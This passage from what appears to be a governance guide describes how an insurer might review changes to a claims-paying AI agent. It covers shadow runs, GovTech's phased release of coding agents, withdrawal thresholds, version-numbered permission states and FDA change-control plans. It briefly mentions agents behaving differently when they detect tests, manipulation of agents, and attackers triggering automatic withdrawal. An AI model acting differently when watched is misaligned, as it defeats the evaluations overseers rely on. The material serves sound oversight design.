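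*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing logs alone are often not enough to determine the risk of a changed agent, so organisations have to plan in advance how to get the evidence they need.

The insurer can get that evidence from a shadow run, in which the changed agent works on live claims for two weeks while the payment system records each payment it would have made and sends nothing. Handlers decide the claims as before, without seeing the agent's choices. At 2,000 claims a month, this produces about 1,000 cases from the agent's real workload. IMDA advises checking the whole sequence of steps and tool calls as well as the final result, so the insurer should also look for correct payments that the agent reached through dangerous steps.

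Shajari warns that agents in general may behave differently in tests if they can tell them from real work. Using live claims also reduces this problem. But because a shadow run has no real consequences, the insurer won't discover how the agent handles a rejected payment until some payments are real. Similarly, simulated trading in Shajari's field can't fully show what happens when an order is only partly filled or a provider fails.

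### GovTech's phased release

A staged release limits the damage an agent can do while the organisation learns about the remaining problems. IMDA suggests gradually expanding the agent's users, tools and access to systems. In one of its case studies, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) did this with coding agents.

In October 2025 GovTech gave its staff two coding agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. It had first tested for common failures and attacks, including manipulation of the agent and compromised tool servers. The first phase had three limits:

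- **Users.** Only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because it could train this smaller group.
- **Tools.** The agents could use their built-in functions but could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.
- **Systems.** The agents could work only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had less access to data.

During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring for the wider release. It also tried out a way for developers to connect agents to approved tool servers from an isolated environment and had testers attack the safeguards. It added a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026.

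The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case study in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's developers would get the approved tool connections first, and the rest of government would get them gradually, starting with the one for the design program Figma. New users would therefore start with fewer tools than GovTech's own staff, which should make it easier to tell whether a problem comes from the users or the tools.

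GovTech also changed its safeguards after the first phase. Its isolated environments had been complicated to set up, so it adopted simpler ones built into the coding tools. To relieve tired reviewers, it let users choose a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can run some commands without asking for approval. This was sensible, but it also gave the agent more autonomy, so it was a change of role that needed its own evidence.

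The case study is GovTech's own account and gives no error rates, incident counts or criteria for moving to the second phase. It shows that a large organisation can release agents this way, but not how much harm the limits prevented.

The insurer could follow its shadow run with a month in which the agent pays only 200 claims, all from one airline, and handlers recheck each payment the next day. Before that month begins, the insurer should decide what result would allow the agent to move to the next stage. Otherwise, the insurer may move it on just because the month is over.

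### Conditions for withdrawal

The approval should also state when the insurer will withdraw the new permission. An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.3% would make about 6 mistaken payments in a month of 2,000 claims. Suppose handlers recheck every payment in the first full month, and the insurer withdraws the permission at the twelfth mistake. That agent would lose the permission only about 2% of the time, while one with a 1% error rate would lose it 98% of the time. Some mistakes, such as a payment to someone who never made a claim, should end the trial immediately.

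IMDA recommends choosing a response for each kind of alert, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt. AWS recommends returning automatically to the previous version when quality falls below a threshold, and testing that procedure every quarter. To return to its previous version, the insurer needs handlers with about 100 free hours a month. If it has moved them to other work, it can switch off the agent but can't process the claims. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do a task that agents have taken over.

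Automatic withdrawal creates its own risk, because someone can trigger it on purpose. Shajari describes an attacker who makes the agent appear faulty so that the system keeps restricting it. A fraudster might similarly submit strange claims just to stop payments to everyone else. Shajari suggests acting immediately on confirmed, serious failures but seeking more evidence for ambiguous ones.

### Actions approved before the change

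If the agent passes, the insurer records the new baseline: the agent's permissions and configuration, the test results, the conditions assumed in those tests, the loss limit and the person who accepted that limit. But actions approved under the old baseline may still be waiting to take effect.

Shajari's version numbers, which stopped the queued trading order in the earlier example, deal with this. Each number stands for one state of the agent's authority, and the number advances only when the agent gains or loses permissions.

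Shajari tested this with a simulated trading agent. In one scenario, the agent began in state 1, where it could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The simulated market then entered conditions that the agent's tests hadn't covered, so the system moved to state 2, where the agent could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its permissions in state 3 rather than state 1, so an old order would need a new approval even though the agent could again place orders of that size.

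Another scenario tested the refusal by having the system approve an action in state 1, move to state 2 and then receive the old action. A gateway in front of the simulated broker refused it, so the broker received no request. As a comparison, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme. The state number stayed the same, so earlier approvals remained valid.

These tests show that the mechanism works as designed in one trading program. Shajari both built the system and wrote the tests, and didn't compare the system with a well-made alternative. The test handed the old order directly to the gateway, so it didn't cover a real queue. It also didn't cover a change that arrives after the gateway's check but before an outside broker completes the trade. To close that gap for payments, the insurer's bank might have to check the number too. The number also can't advance until someone or something detects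 the change.

### Approving future changes in advance

The insurer will probably replace the agent's language model several times a year. It could go through all seven steps each time, or approve the tests once and accept any later model that passes them.

US medical-device regulation has a detailed version of the second approach. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The new version keeps this principle (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

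According to the December 2024 text, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, with the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will install it and tell users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

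If a manufacturer can't resolve a change's failed test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA recommends testing changes individually and together, and comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original guards against the build-up of small changes.

A plan can cover retraining on new data or adding support for a new make of scanner, but it can't take the device outside its intended use. It should contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan generally requires another submission. Although the guidance isn't binding, a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law.

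The insurer's advance approval of model swaps, suggested earlier, could follow the same pattern. The insurer would compare each new model with both the original and the current one, using past claims that the agent's developers haven't seen. The approval couldn't cover a move from delayed-flight claims to medical claims, because that would change the agent's purpose.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody outside the company reviews each change before it happens. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed an authorised plan, even when the manufacturer later submits the device again. If the tests miss an important kind of error, every change made under the plan can repeat it. The insurer should therefore review the plan itself whenever an error that the tests should have caught reaches a customer.

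### Whether the review is worth the trouble

Reviews delay useful changes. At three minutes a claim and $40 an hour, handling the flight-delay claims costs the insurer $4,000 a month. A two-week shadow run and a month of restricted payments would delay most of the savings by six weeks and cost about $6,000.

Suppose a faulty agent would pay 5% of these claims wrongly, and the fault would last two months if the review didn't find it. The loss would be $20,000, so the six-week review is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 30%. The shadow run alone costs about $2,000, so it would be worthwhile at a 10% chance if it found the same fault. For claims where each error costs $1,320, the six-week review would be worthwhile at about 2%. The objection therefore supports a short review for cheap, simple claims, but gives little support for skipping the review of expensive ones.

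Teams can also split a change to avoid a strict review. They might request access to the payment system in March, describe it as a way to check whether payments have arrived, then ask in June to end human review of "routine" claims. Reviewers can catch this by comparing every request with the approved baseline, provided the baseline is fixed. They can also require teams to name the larger project each request belongs to, then assess that project as a whole.

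These rules don't help if a team bypasses the process, which AWS warns can happen with urgent changes. An emergency route can reduce the temptation. The insurer could let one manager grant a permission for 48 hours, after which it expires unless the normal reviewers approve it. AWS also suggests passing a request to a backup approver when the first doesn't respond, or approving it automatically if the risk is low.

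Frequent reviews can become as routine as any other approval, with the same fatigue. Leaving minor changes to automated tests is the best remedy, because reviewers then see fewer requests and more of them matter. The insurer could also test the reviewers as it tests its handlers, by submitting a deliberately flawed request now and then. With so few requests, this would be a rough check. If they caught all ten flawed requests in a year, the insurer could be confident only that they miss fewer than about 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

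AWS recommends tracking how long approvals take and changing any process that is too slow or catches too few problems. It gives no figures for how many harmful changes its tiers stop, so an organisation that adopts them has to collect its own.

### Event-based and calendar reviews

This process begins when somebody reports a change. A review triggered by a change can block a new permission before the agent uses it, but it doesn't happen if nobody notices the change. A scheduled review happens regardless, so it is better at finding gradual drift and changes made by vendors, but it may come months after the change.

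AWS combines a review of each change with the quarterly check mentioned earlier. It also recommends keeping a list of which agents depend on which business processes, so that a change to a process automatically alerts the agents' owners. The owners then learn of some drift when it happens rather than at the next calendar review.

Like an audit, a calendar review has to come sooner when the agent makes more decisions. The insurer could schedule one after every 30,000 decisions, or about every three months at the current rate. Each review also needs a latest date, because the agent's surroundings can change even when it makes few decisions.

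An event-based review examines the proposed change, while a calendar review should compare the agent's whole role with the approved baseline, including changes that seemed too small to matter individually. The insurer can make the calendar review harder to skip by giving every approval an expiry date. If nobody renews the agent's permission to pay flight-delay claims, the payment system stops accepting its login and the claims go back to the handlers.
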